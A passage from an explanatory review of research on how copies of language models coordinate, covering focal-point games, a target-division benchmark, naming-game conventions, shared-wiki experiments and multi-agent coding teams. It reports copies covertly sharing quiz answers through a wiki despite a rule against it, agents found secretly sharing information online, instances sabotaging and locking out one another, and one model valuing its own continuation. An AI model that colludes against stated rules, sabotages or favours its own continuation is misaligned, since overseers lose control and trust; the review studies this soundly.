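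The models also relied on the order of the options. A third list contained Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People mostly chose Florida, while the models tended to choose whichever option came first. Two copies that both did this would match if they saw the same list, but the researchers shuffled the options, so the first one varied. A prompt that recommended choosing the odd one out led nearly all the models to choose Ontario, the only option outside the United States, and raised their matching score to the human level.

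More reasoning didn't improve matching on these lists. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-oss-120B wrote longer and more elaborate arguments but often still chose the first option. On Ballestero and colleagues' open-ended questions, by contrast, reasoning models responded more strongly to the reward for matching. The two studies used different models and measured reasoning differently, so we can't tell from them whether more reasoning helps in general.

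Aharon and colleagues also tested a game in which the players' interests partly conflict. Two players see a board of discs with point values, and each decides which player should get each disc. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. Paired with recorded human players, GPT-oss-120B behaved much like a program that gives every disc to the nearest player, and both sides earned high scores. Players can use distance as a common rule for dividing the discs, whereas the open-ended divergence questions offered no such rule.

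### Sharing some targets and dividing others

Real tasks often require a team to work together on some parts and split up on others. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DivvyBench, a test in which two agents have ten steps to take eight targets, such as coloured balls. Both agents choose a target at the same time and can't send messages. Some targets require exactly one agent, and if both choose the same one, they collide and get nothing. Others require both agents to choose them in the same step. The team succeeds only if it takes all eight.

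In the main experiments, both agents were copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model released in February 2026. Their prompts differed only in one line, which called one agent the Leader and the other the Follower. The table compares three ways of reasoning, and each figure is based on 150 attempts.

| Method | Targets to divide | Targets to share | Both kinds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason about the scene and act | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% | 64.7% |
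| Predict the partner, then respond | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% | 71.1% |
| Theory of Scene | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

With the first method, the copies usually chose the same target. This worked when they had to share a target but caused collisions when they had to divide the targets between them. Predicting the partner helped them divide targets but made them worse at sharing one.

For example, suppose both copies think the red ball is the obvious choice and the blue ball is next. If they have to choose different balls, each may predict that the other will choose red, and so choose blue itself. Both predictions are then wrong, and the copies end up with the same ball. If they have to choose the same ball, each correctly predicts that the other will choose red and does the same. But if several balls are equally obvious, random sampling may lead the copies to make different predictions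 and therefore choose different balls when they are trying to match.

The measured accuracy fits this explanation. The agents predicted their partner's next choice correctly more than 90% of the time when they had to share targets. They needed predictions most when they had to divide the targets, but accuracy was then 34% on the first step and about 30% afterwards, even though by then they could see what the partner had done.

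Theory of Scene is a set of instructions that replaces prediction. At every step, each agent:

- describes the current scene;
- decides whether the roles and the scene already assign each agent its part, or whether the agents are working on the same targets;
- decides whether each target needs both agents, only one agent, or several stages in order;
- works out a division for the whole team and carries out its own part.

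For example, both copies might take the balls in the order the scene lists them. If they have to share a ball, both choose the first one on the list. If they have to divide the balls, they split the same list between Leader and Follower. Because the copies reason alike, they usually arrive at the same plan, and the role determines which part each carries out.

Copies needed both distinct roles and the reasoning prompted by the new instructions to divide the targets reliably. At a temperature of 0, copies labelled Leader and Follower never succeeded without the new instructions. Copies with the instructions but no distinct roles succeeded in 0.7% of attempts. Adding the labels "A0" and "A1" raised this to 92.7%, and Leader and Follower raised it to 100%. Copies without distinct roles still succeeded every time when they only had to share targets. Raising their temperature to 0.7 increased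 their success at dividing targets from 0.7% to only 12.7%.

Yuan and colleagues also gave the predicting agents the same instructions about roles and targets. Their success rate at dividing rose from 72.7% to 88.7%, but their success rate at sharing fell from 86.7% to 68.7%. These agents still based their actions on what they expected their partner to do, so having the same instructions didn't always lead to compatible actions.

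The copies also depend on seeing the scene in the same way. When the researchers reversed the list of targets for one agent, copies using the first method each went for the first item on their own list, so they divided the targets successfully 94.7% of the time but never succeeded at sharing. Theory of Scene still succeeded 99.3% of the time at dividing and 93.3% at sharing, and its agents often sorted the targets by name to recover a common order. Its success rate fell to 83.3% when a scene contained both kinds of target.

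The predicting method did better when the partner wasn't a copy. Its average rose from 71.1% to 83.8% when Gemma 4 26B replaced one of the two agents. Theory of Scene succeeded every time with this mixed pair, so its advantage doesn't depend on identical weights.

Yuan and colleagues tested seven methods on four small or medium-sized open models from the Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS families, and Theory of Scene did best with every model. But the instructions already list the kinds of target and require the agents to put the targets in a standard order. The near-perfect scores therefore show that copies can apply a shared rule consistently, but they are weaker evidence about whether copies would come up with one on their own.

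### Telling a model that its partner is a copy

In principle, a model could use the information that its partner is a copy. In a matching task, it could give its usual answer, as long as it gives that answer reliably. In a divergence task, it could choose at random.

Ballestero and colleagues repeated their experiment and told the models that the other player was a person using "an identical copy of you". As expected, the models' written reasoning referred more often to answers that stand out to both players when matching was rewarded, and to randomising when differing was rewarded. But their answers hardly changed. Agreement rose by 1.7 percentage points when matching was rewarded and fell by 2.0 points when differing was. Telling the models instead that the other player was another person had similarly small effects.

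In the Cat and Dog game, the same kind of information made play worse. Hayler and colleagues added a notice that the partner was "an identical instance of yourself" and that the two instances had different roles. Without the notice, GPT-5.2 playing as Alice chose the safe option, removing the wall, about 75% of the time. With the notice, it did so only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob could not learn from the light which animal it was.

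When the animal was a dog, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed the wall more than 95% of the time without the notice, but only about half the time with it. With the notice, they also guessed more often as Bob when they should have ended the game. Hayler and colleagues conclude that the models act as though they have a consistent idea of the natural code when they don't. Gemini 3 Pro, which reliably used "on" to mean cat, could coordinate with a copy of itself without the notice.

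These results are consistent if knowing about a copy helps only when the model has a reliable habit. For most of Ballestero and colleagues' questions, the models already had a fairly strong default answer, so the notice about the copy added little. GPT-5.2 had no reliable code for the light, and the notice encouraged it to depend on a code anyway.

A notice can also change behaviour when the partner isn't a copy. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested this in a 20-round public goods game. In every round, two players each receive 10 points and choose how many to put into a common pool. The program multiplies the pool by 1.6 and splits it equally, so each point contributed returns 0.8 points to each player. Each player gets 16 points if both contribute everything and 10 if neither contributes anything, but each does better by contributing less, whatever the other contributes.

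GPT-4o played against Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick against Qwen3 235B. In some games, the researchers falsely told each model that it was playing against itself, and in others only that it was playing another AI agent. They also told some models to prioritise collective welfare and others to maximise their own points. The table shows how much the false statement changed average contributions when both players had the same instruction.

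| Model | Both told to prioritise collective welfare | Both told to maximise their own points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 | +2.6 |

Models that expected to play themselves contributed less when told to be cooperative and more when told to be selfish. This may be because each model expected its supposed copy to behave less extremely than its own instructions suggested, but the experiment doesn't test this.

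The effect also depended heavily on the prompt. In the first study, the researchers repeated the rules and the partner's name every round and asked for the model's reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes remarked on the repetition and in one game counted seven reminders. Long and Teplica then reworded the instructions, dropped the reminders and asked only for a number. The differences in both columns of the table shrank to less than 0.7 points, and some reversed. The original result therefore reflects how the researchers gave the notice as much as how the models treat their copies.

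Other models respond to the mere mention of similarity. In Kundu and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B sometimes cooperated after reading that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, without learning how similar their partner was.

*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) examines three more recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1. It measures, among other things, how many credits a model will give up so that another agent can have more. GPT-5.6 Sol placed some value on credits that went to its own continuation or to a model with similar goals. It also let its continuation have tasks it would have preferred to do itself. Cooperation based on predicting what a copy will do would have been especially useful here, but the paper finds no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol used it. Its generosity towards close copies looked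 more like concern for their welfare.

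## What changes when many copies share a setting and see what others have done?

Most copies in the two-player tests answered without seeing what anyone else had chosen. Copies that meet repeatedly, or write where others can read, can adjust to what they observe. A group may settle on a choice that a test of one copy would not have predicted.

### Conventions that form through play

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) used the naming game, a standard model of how a group comes to share a word. The usual population was 24 instances of one language model. At each step, the program paired two instances at random, and each picked a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent saw the choices and points from its last five interactions. The program shuffled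 the list for every agent so that they couldn't coordinate by picking the first letter shown. The prompt described a game with one partner and didn't mention a population, so the agents had no stated reason to seek agreement across the group.

Populations of all four models tested (three versions of Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) nevertheless each settled on a single letter. All except those of Llama 2, the oldest model, did so within about 15 rounds, where a round has as many pairings as there are agents. Populations of 200 also agreed in a similar number of rounds.

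Llama 3.1's behaviour with only two letters, Q and M, suggests how this happens. An agent used the same letter again after 99.4% of matches and switched letters after 97.3% of mismatches. Two agents that met again immediately after a mismatch would usually both switch and mismatch again, but in a population they mostly meet someone else. As one letter becomes more common, agents match on it more often and their memories fill up with it.

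### A preference that appears only in the group

In 40 runs per model with the letters Q and M, M won every time with Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, 36 times with Llama 2 and 26 times with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both letters earned the same reward, and agents with empty memories showed no statistically significant preference for either. Flint Ashery and colleagues call the group's preference a collective bias.

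They traced the preference for M to how Llama 3.1 responds to its memories. An agent that has played Q and then M, and failed to match its partner both times, next picks M 55% of the time. If the model treated the letters alike, an agent that had played M and then Q would pick Q 55% of the time, but it picks M 85% of the time. By the third interaction, the overall chance of picking M has risen from 51% to 56%, and further play amplifies the difference. Testing a single copy on its first choice would not have revealed this preference.

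Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may just be repeating what they have read about such games. They showed the prompt to 14 models, and most identified a coordination game and identified repeating the same choice as the best move after a match. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that the models they asked all treated the game as having a single opponent. If agents stuck to the first letter that worked, different pairs would stick to different letters and the population would never agree.

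Knowledge of coordination games could well explain why the agents try to match. It doesn't explain why they would choose M over Q, since the game gives no reason to prefer either. Whether the habit of repeating a successful choice comes from reading about games also matters little to how copies coordinate, because every copy has the habit either way.

### How a minority can overturn a convention

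Flint Ashery and colleagues then started with populations that fully agreed on one letter and added agents that always used the other. The whole population switched to the other letter if there were enough of these committed agents, but otherwise stayed in a mixed state.

| Model | Population | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 | 11 |
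| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 |

The number of committed agents needed ranges from none to two-thirds of the population. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without any committed agents. Llama 3 is hard to compare with the others because its agents remembered only three interactions. An earlier experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%.

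### Larger groups are more predictable

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) varied population size in a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. Running thousands of language models would have cost too much, so they recorded how likely a model is to choose each of two words for each of the 1,365 possible states of a memory of up to five interactions. They then simulated agents that followed these probabilities, and checked that small simulated populations behaved like populations of real models.

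The experiments covered eleven pairs of words and four models. As the population grew, one word of each pair won more often. Above a certain size, that word won every time the population reached agreement. This size was two agents when Llama 3.1 chose between "short" and "tall", but around 10,000 when the Qwen model chose between "Black" and "White".

Chance matters less in a large group because individual differences average out. Suppose each agent independently has a 52% chance of picking a particular word. Among 24 agents, the share that picks it will typically vary by about 10 percentage points, far more than the 2-point lean above 50%. Among 10,000 agents, it will vary by only half a point, so the favoured word almost always starts ahead. In the naming game, the lean can also develop later, as agents build up memories. For example, single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but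 populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

The winning word also depends on the model. Single agents of all four models had nearly the same initial preferences between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi-4 populations settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his".

These results complicate the idea that conventions are arbitrary, because a large population of one model picks the same word in every run even though either word would have earned the same reward. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that such a regularity is not a norm, partly because repeated runs no longer produce different outcomes. Two large populations of the same model that had never met would probably coordinate at once, unlike two self-play pairs that had settled on different levers.

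Agents can also follow a majority more directly. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports how three models' choices between two opinions depend on the current opinions of the rest of the group. As group size increased from 20 to 500 agents, the majority's influence stayed about the same or grew slightly, while the agents' own bias towards one opinion tended to weaken.

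### Meeting on the same page

According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, researchers found in 2026 that AI agents meant to work separately had been sharing information in common online places. *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game for 2 to 128 copies of a model to measure how often they meet like this without arranging it.

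The copies take the same four-question quiz. Each question asks for a statistic about a different US state, and the program makes up the answers so that no copy can know them from training. Each copy's notes contain two of the four answers, so half the copies have the answer to any given question. The copies share a wiki with no search function or list of pages, so a copy can find a page only by typing its exact title. In each round, a copy can add text to one page, then read one page and answer. One copy can help another only if both choose the same title.

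The prompt forbids sharing answers and doesn't mention that the other players are copies. Tan and colleagues define the collusion rate as the percentage of opportunities in which a copy that lacks an answer reads it on another copy's page and uses it.

| Model | 2 copies | 16 copies | 128 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24% | 38% | 46% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 58% | 87% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 22% | 42% |
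| Qwen3-32B | 0% | 3% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34% | 73% | 93% |
| Average | 17% | 39% | 56% |

The rate rises mainly because a copy needs to match only one of the copies that have posted the answer. With two copies there is one possible match, and with 128 there are 64. This makes the task easier than the naming game, where the whole population has to agree.

### Same model and different models

Copies of one model often chose the same title because they defaulted to the same wording. Tan and colleagues call what stands out to a copy before it has seen what other copies did "default salience". After the state's name, Qwen3-8B wrote "construction occupation share" 51% of the time, and Gemma never did. Gemma wrote "Construction Employment Share" 76% of the time, compared with less than 4% for Qwen3-8B.

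If pₜ is the share of one model's copies that choose title t, and qₜ is the share for another model, two copies that choose independently will match with probability:

M = sum over all titles of pₜ × qₜ

For two copies of the same model, qₜ equals pₜ. Two Qwen3-8B copies match with probability 0.30 and two Gemma copies with probability 0.64, but a Qwen3-8B copy and a Gemma copy match with probability 0.054.

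Now take a large group that is half Qwen3-8B and half Gemma, and pick two copies at random. Both are Qwen a quarter of the time, both are Gemma a quarter of the time, and they differ half the time. The chance that they choose the same title is:

0.25 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.054 + 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.262

In a mix of four copies of each model, Tan and colleagues measured 0.264. The average of the two same-model figures is 0.47, so mixing the models cost a little over 0.2. In general, if a fraction x of the copies are Gemma, the mix falls below the weighted average by:

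x(1 − x) × sum over all titles of (pₜ − qₜ)²

A sum of squares can't be negative, so a mixed group can't match more often than this average. A group's match rate equals the average only if the two models choose each title at the same rate as each other, or if the group contains only one of them.

The collusion rate also fell, from an average of 56% in groups of eight copies of one model to 45% in the group of four Qwen3-8B and four Gemma copies. Copies found answers mostly on pages written by their own model. The Qwen copies in the mixed group had a rate of 40%, close to the 37% for four Qwen copies on their own, so the Gemma copies hardly helped them.

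### Why pairs predict small groups

Tan and colleagues could predict the rate in groups of up to 16 copies from games with only two. For each reader, they estimate the chance π that any one copy with the answer has posted it under the title the reader chose. If h copies have the answer and act independently, the chance that at least one has posted it there is:

1 − (1 − π)ʰ

The prediction is the average of this over all the readers, adjusted for readers that ignore what they find and for wrong guesses that other copies post.

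Suppose half the readers choose a popular title, where each copy with the answer posts it 40% of the time, and the other half choose titles that nobody else uses. With two copies, one has the answer, and readers find it 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the time. With 16 copies, eight have it, and readers find it 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁸) = 49% of the time. More copies can't raise this above 50%, because half the readers always look in the wrong place. If every reader instead had a 20% chance of matching each copy with the answer, readers would find it 1 − 0.8⁸ = 83% of the time with 16 copies. Predicting how well many copies coordinate therefore requires knowing how their choices vary, as well as how often two copies match on average.

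For the five models in the table, the predictions for 4, 8 and 16 copies were typically within 1 or 2 percentage points of the measured rate. Groups of these sizes therefore behave much like independent copies with the same habits.

### What copies do after reading what others wrote

With 64 or 128 copies, the predictions were typically off by about 7 points, and most models did better than predicted. Gemma reached 93% with 128 copies, compared with a predicted 79%. Copies in a large group read pages that many others have written on. This gives them a second kind of salience, precedent, in which an option stands out because others have visibly chosen it.

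Copies of Gemma posted more often after reading a page with more notes. In groups of 64, copies that had read a page with 16 to 31 notes in the first round posted their own answer in the second round 38% of the time, compared with 68% for those that had read a page with 32 to 63 notes. To test whether the page caused the increase, Tan and colleagues placed a page from a 64-copy game in games with only two copies. Posting rose from about 20% to 63%, close to the 67% in the large group.

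Tan and colleagues conclude that the notes worked as a norm, by showing Gemma's copies that others posted. The copies apparently weren't returning a favour, since posting rose to 42% when the notes answered the question the reader had needed answered, but to 65% when the same notes gave an answer about another state. The wording also mattered, because the same values written as bare numbers didn't raise posting.

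Qwen3-8B's results departed from the prediction for a different reason. In games with two copies, some readers stopped using the wiki after finding a page that held only their own note. Of 72 copies that found no one else's note, 23 later stopped reading and writing, while none of the 28 that found another copy's note did. Few copies in a large group find only their own note, and the share of readers that stopped using the wiki fell from 23% with two copies to 1% with 128. Accounting for this raised the prediction for 128 copies from 75% to 86%, almost exactly the measured rate. The researchers looked for this explanation only after seeing the error, so the close fit is weaker evidence than a correct advance prediction.

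Precedent doesn't always increase coordination. Qwen3-14B's copies posted less often in larger groups, and its rate with 128 copies was slightly below the prediction.

### Telling copies that they share weights

Tan and colleagues also tested whether copies coordinate better when told that they are copies. One version of the prompt said that other instances of the same agent were taking the quiz, and another said that these were "copies of you", with the same weights and instructions. The table shows how much the second version changed Gemma's collusion rate compared with the first.

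| Copies | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 2 | +5.0 |
| 4 | +18.0 |
| 8 | +11.2 |
| 16 | +4.7 |
| 32 | +0.1 |
| 64 | −1.8 |

The changes for 2, 16 and 32 copies are too small to distinguish from chance. In every case, Gemma's copies put 91% to 95% of their first notes under one title with either prompt. The statement about weights therefore changed whether the copies posted but had almost no effect on how often they chose the same title.

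In groups of four, the statement raised posting by 21 points when the prompt gave the true number of copies, but by only about 5 when it falsely said there were 64. The results contradicted the researchers' expectation that the statement would matter more in large groups, where copies have more of each other's notes to respond to.

In the two-player tests, too, telling models that their partner was a copy had little effect on how often their answers matched. Gemma's response to a small group is a partial exception, but it doesn't look like the result of predicting which title another copy would choose.

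### Capability did not predict the rate

More capable models were no better at this kind of meeting. Within the Qwen3 family, the 8-billion-parameter model had the highest rate in groups of four or more, and the largest model had the lowest rate at every group size. Tan and colleagues also compared 14 models in groups of 16 and ranked them by accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and short reasoning. The rate showed no clear trend with accuracy unless the models were told not to share. Under that rule, it fell as accuracy rose, but this depended on four Claude models that almost never shared.

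Claude Opus 4.6's rate was 0% when the prompt forbade sharing answers and 55% when it didn't, so its copies could settle on the same title but followed the rule. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely used the wiki with or without the rule. The results depended on which titles a model's copies found obvious and how readily they posted, and neither necessarily improves with general ability. The comparison doesn't show how precedent affects strong models, because only open models with up to 32 billion parameters played in the largest groups.

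### Working together on software

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with both loosely and closely connected work. A wiki needs only one successful match, while a team building a program has to keep many changing parts compatible.

In the looser task, 45 agents with identical prompts looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each had its own virtual machine and could talk to the others on a shared forum. The agents built tools and came to specialise in different kinds of flaw. A group of Claude Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents that worked separately, but the group processed about four times as much text and could search more widely. Within the code the separate agents were told to search, the two methods were about equally efficient. If one agent misses a flaw, the others can carry on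 unaffected.

Anthropic then asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game. Each group consisted of copies of one of five Claude models and worked for 12 hours. The agents again had separate machines and a forum, but now shared one code repository. The researchers measured how many proposed changes the agents merged into the main version and how much they worked on each other's files.

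| Model | Proposed changes | Work on shared files |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Few merged, especially in large groups | Agents edited the same files, often in conflicting ways |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most merged | Agents mostly kept to their own files |
| Sonnet 5 | Most merged | Agents shared files more |

With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but both left most of them unresolved. The next models avoided conflicts largely by working separately, and only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged its changes. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. All the resulting games were poor, so a high merge rate didn't mean a good game.

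Coordination is harder when agents' tasks depend on each other, because one agent's change can invalidate work another has started. Ten agents form 45 pairs that might conflict, and 80 agents form 3,160. Shared habits can also lead copies to the same part of the work. In an early version of the experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started simultaneously gave their code branches the same name. In another test, Anthropic asked a group to build something impressive, and over half the agents chose one of two kinds of program, even though they could have discussed it first.

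Teams of copies can still finish a large, connected project. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel, for about $20,000. According to UT Austin lecture slides on the project, one dependency can block all 16 agents, in which case adding more would not help.

Having the same weights also doesn't prevent conflict when copies have incompatible instructions. Anthropic told three instances of one model to convert the same program, each into a different language, without telling them about each other. With every model tested, the instances soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. Mythos 5 instances eventually agreed to a truce in 98% of runs. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one instance locking the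 others out or never settled.

Seeing what others think can also lead a group to the wrong answer. In another of Anthropic's tests, four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, and the facts that favoured the better one were divided among them. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17% to 36%.

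### Where the convention is stored

In self-play, agents learn a convention through training, which changes their weights. The weights stay fixed in all of these language-model experiments, so a convention has to come from habits the copies already have or from a record of what others did.

| Source of the convention | Would a new copy follow it at once? | What could change it? | Would a separate run produce the same one? |
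|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play training | Yes | More training | Often not |
| Default salience | Usually, with a similar prompt | A different prompt or model | Usually |
| Memories or a shared page | Only after seeing some of the record | New entries, or losing the old ones | Not reliably in small groups, more often in large ones |

A new agent joins a naming game with an empty memory, so it has no record of which letter the others use. It can learn the letter within a few interactions because the models readily adjust to recent partners. This adaptability also lets a committed minority overturn the convention without retraining. A self-play Hanabi agent, by contrast, has learned its signals before the first move but rarely adapts them to a new partner.

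## How closely do deployed copies resemble agents trained by self-play?

Hanabi agents that have trained together play almost perfectly, but their success is evidence about deployed copies of a language model only to the extent that the copies resemble those agents. The table compares the two on six points, and its last column gives the likely effect of each difference on coordination among the copies.

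| Point of comparison | Self-play agents | Deployed copies | Effect on deployed copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical weights | Usually, though some pairs are separate networks that learned together | Yes, if the provider runs one version for all of them | Little or none |
| Inputs | Same rules and format, different observations | Different instructions, tools and histories | Harder to match, easier to divide up work |
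| Random sampling | Training removes most of it where agents need to match | Often considerable | Harder to match, easier to divide up work |
| Names learned from text | None | Yes | Easier to match, with other models too |
| Joint reward in training | Yes, in cooperative tasks | Only if the developer trained the model in teams | Harder where it is missing |
| Practice on the task | A great deal, with the same partner | Often none | No code ready in advance, but more ability to adapt |

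### Weights and inputs

A copy's behavior depends on its input as well as its weights. A Hanabi agent's observations always have the same format, so it never has to infer what kind of situation it is in. A deployed copy reads its customer's instructions, a list of tools and perhaps a long conversation, and its behavior depends on the kind of situation it infers from them.

Small changes in wording can alter a model's choice. Hayler and colleagues reworded the Cat and Dog game without changing its payoffs. When they replaced "on" and "off" with a red and a blue light, GPT models playing Alice removed the wall more often. Qwen3-14B removed it less often and ended the game more often, and translating the whole description into German strengthened this tendency. Two copies of Qwen3-14B that read the same task in different languages could therefore play it differently.

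Copies can also know the same convention but disagree about whether it applies. Human Hanabi players often follow the Good Touch Principle, which says that every card a hint points out will eventually be played. When Hayler and colleagues had language models play a small version of Hanabi, a common failure was that the player who received a hint assumed this principle applied while the player who gave it did not.

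### A worked example of differing inputs

Suppose one copy has to leave a message in one of ten places and another has to look for it. The model has a code for shared work, such as "use the file called NOTES". A copy follows the code whenever it recognises the situation as shared work. If either copy fails to recognise it, they match by luck one time in ten. These probabilities are illustrative, not measured. If b is the chance that both copies recognise the situation, then:

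match rate = b + 0.1 × (1 − b)

Suppose each copy recognises the situation 80% of the time. If the two do so independently, b is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and they match 68% of the time. If recognition is fully correlated, so that both recognise it or neither does, b is 0.8 and they match 82% of the time.

| Chance that each copy recognises the situation | Match rate, independent | Match rate, as correlated as possible |
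|---|---|---|
| 100% and 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% and 80% | 68% | 82% |
| 95% and 65% | 66% | 69% |

In the last row, the copies have different instructions, and one copy's instructions make the shared work more obvious. The average chance of recognition is still 80%, but correlation now adds only 3 points to the chance that both copies recognise the situation, because that chance can't be higher than the chance for the copy less likely to recognise it.

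Copies with identical weights don't necessarily recognise the same situations. If each copy recognises 80% of situations, they might all recognise the same 80%, in which case recognition is fully correlated. Or each copy might have an independent 80% chance in every situation, because of random sampling or unrelated details in its own instructions. Recognition is therefore more likely to be correlated when it depends on something all the copies see, such as the wording of a shared page.

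The difference grows with group size. If ten copies must all follow the code, they succeed 80% of the time when their recognition is fully correlated and 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰) when it is independent. Large groups that need only one match, like the readers of the shared wiki, lose much less.

### Sampling, and fitting one role to another

In the two-lever game, training together removes the randomness from the agents' choices. Language models usually haven't been trained this way. If two copies independently choose between two options, and each picks the same favourite 80% of the time, their choices match only 68% of the time. Developers often leave this randomness in place. The Chinese company Moonshot AI reports most results for its Kimi K2.5 model at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities for each next word unchanged.

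Some models are very consistent despite sampling, but this is not always useful. Hayler and colleagues gave several models the same position in Cat and Dog 100 times. As Alice, Qwen3-Max-Thinking consistently turned the light on, whichever animal it saw. As Bob, it guessed "cat" when the light was on. Two copies playing this way would win 10 points when the animal is a cat and lose 10 when it is a dog, for an average of 0. They would do better if Bob ignored the light and ended the game for half a point.

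Identical weights make two senders behave alike and two receivers behave alike, but they don't ensure that a sender and a receiver use the same code. Self-play would soon correct a mismatch between them, because it fits the sender's behavior to the receiver's.

### Names learned from text

A self-play network chooses among numbered outputs that have no meaning before training, and research on zero-shot coordination usually assumes that agents that have not trained together share no names for these outputs. Language models start with meanings learned from text, so they can sometimes coordinate without any practice.

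Hayler and colleagues tested this with the Hint–Guess game, in which players do well by using relationships between the words in the hints and the options. Models that played move by move did as well as people in an earlier study. They also used the same kinds of inference as people, such as mutual exclusivity, the assumption that different words refer to different things. Models that wrote programs for the game did poorly because they relied on rules such as alphabetical order or position in a list.

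Shared names give deployed copies an advantage over self-play agents that have not yet trained. But when two copies coordinate through the ordinary meaning of a word, either might have coordinated just as well with another company's model.

### Training every copy in a team

Whether deployed copies were trained with a shared reward or trained together depends on the developer. Several recent methods train language models in groups, and they differ in which models' behaviour they change and how they assign reward.

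*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) carries self-play over to language models almost directly. One set of weights played both sides of noughts and crosses, a simplified poker game and a negotiation game. The prompt specified which side the model was playing, and updates used both sides' moves. All three games were zero-sum, so the sum of the players' rewards could not guide learning. Training instead used each side's own result minus the average result for that side in that game. When this average was not subtracted, the models soon stopped writing out their reasoning.

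Liu and colleagues tested their model against a different one, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Training raised their model's average win rate over six games from 18.7% to 59.5%. This is weak evidence about how the model would do with teammates, because Gemini was an opponent and optimal policies are interchangeable in two-player zero-sum games. *MARSHAL* (2025) reports that a model trained only on competitive games did significantly worse in a cooperative system than one trained on both competitive and cooperative games.

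*AgentJet* (2026) describes training teams to play Werewolf, a party game in which players vote to eliminate suspected members of a hidden faction. The trained players shared one model, and each received 1 point if its faction won and 0 if it lost. When the whole non-werewolf team trained together, its win rate rose from 23.9% to 41.6%. The agents also learned to coordinate their votes without explicit communication, much as Hanabi agents learn to signal through their moves.

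Other methods train teams of agents for web research. A main agent divides a question into subtasks and sends them to subagents, which search separately and report back. *WideSeek-R1* (2026) uses one shared model for both roles and trains them jointly. Wu, Liu and colleagues do the same in *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) and also examine how to divide credit among the agents.

In their method, only a correct final answer earns a reward. The model makes four attempts at each question, and training reinforces what it did in attempts that scored above the average of the four. If every subagent gets the same credit as the team, a misleading report gains credit when the team succeeds anyway, and a useful report loses credit when the main agent fails to use it. Wu and colleagues therefore have another model label each report as helpful, neutral or harmful. Helpful reports can't lose credit,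 harmful reports can't gain it, and neutral reports get the same credit as the team.

Each training method started from a model that had already learned from examples and answered 72.5% of questions correctly on BrowseComp, a test of hard factual searches. Training both roles with shared credit lowered accuracy to 71.0%, and training only the main agent lowered it to 70.4%. With the labels, accuracy rose to 73.5% and the number of sequential steps per question fell from 403 to 244. Joint reward and practice therefore don't reliably improve a team by themselves, although accuracy differences this small may be partly due to chance.

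Wu and colleagues also measured how much each model gained from access to subagents running on that same model. The table gives accuracy on BrowseComp.

| Model | Working alone | With subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 63.2% | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67.4% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| Ling-3-Flash, before training | 59.0% | 58.0% |
| Ling-3-Flash, after training | 66.5% | 73.5% |

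Ling-3-Flash gained nothing from its copies until Wu and colleagues trained it. The other three models gained 6 to 9 points without that training, though their developers may have trained them to delegate. Subagents leave the main agent with less text to keep track of, so part of the gain may come from better organisation rather than any special fit between copies.

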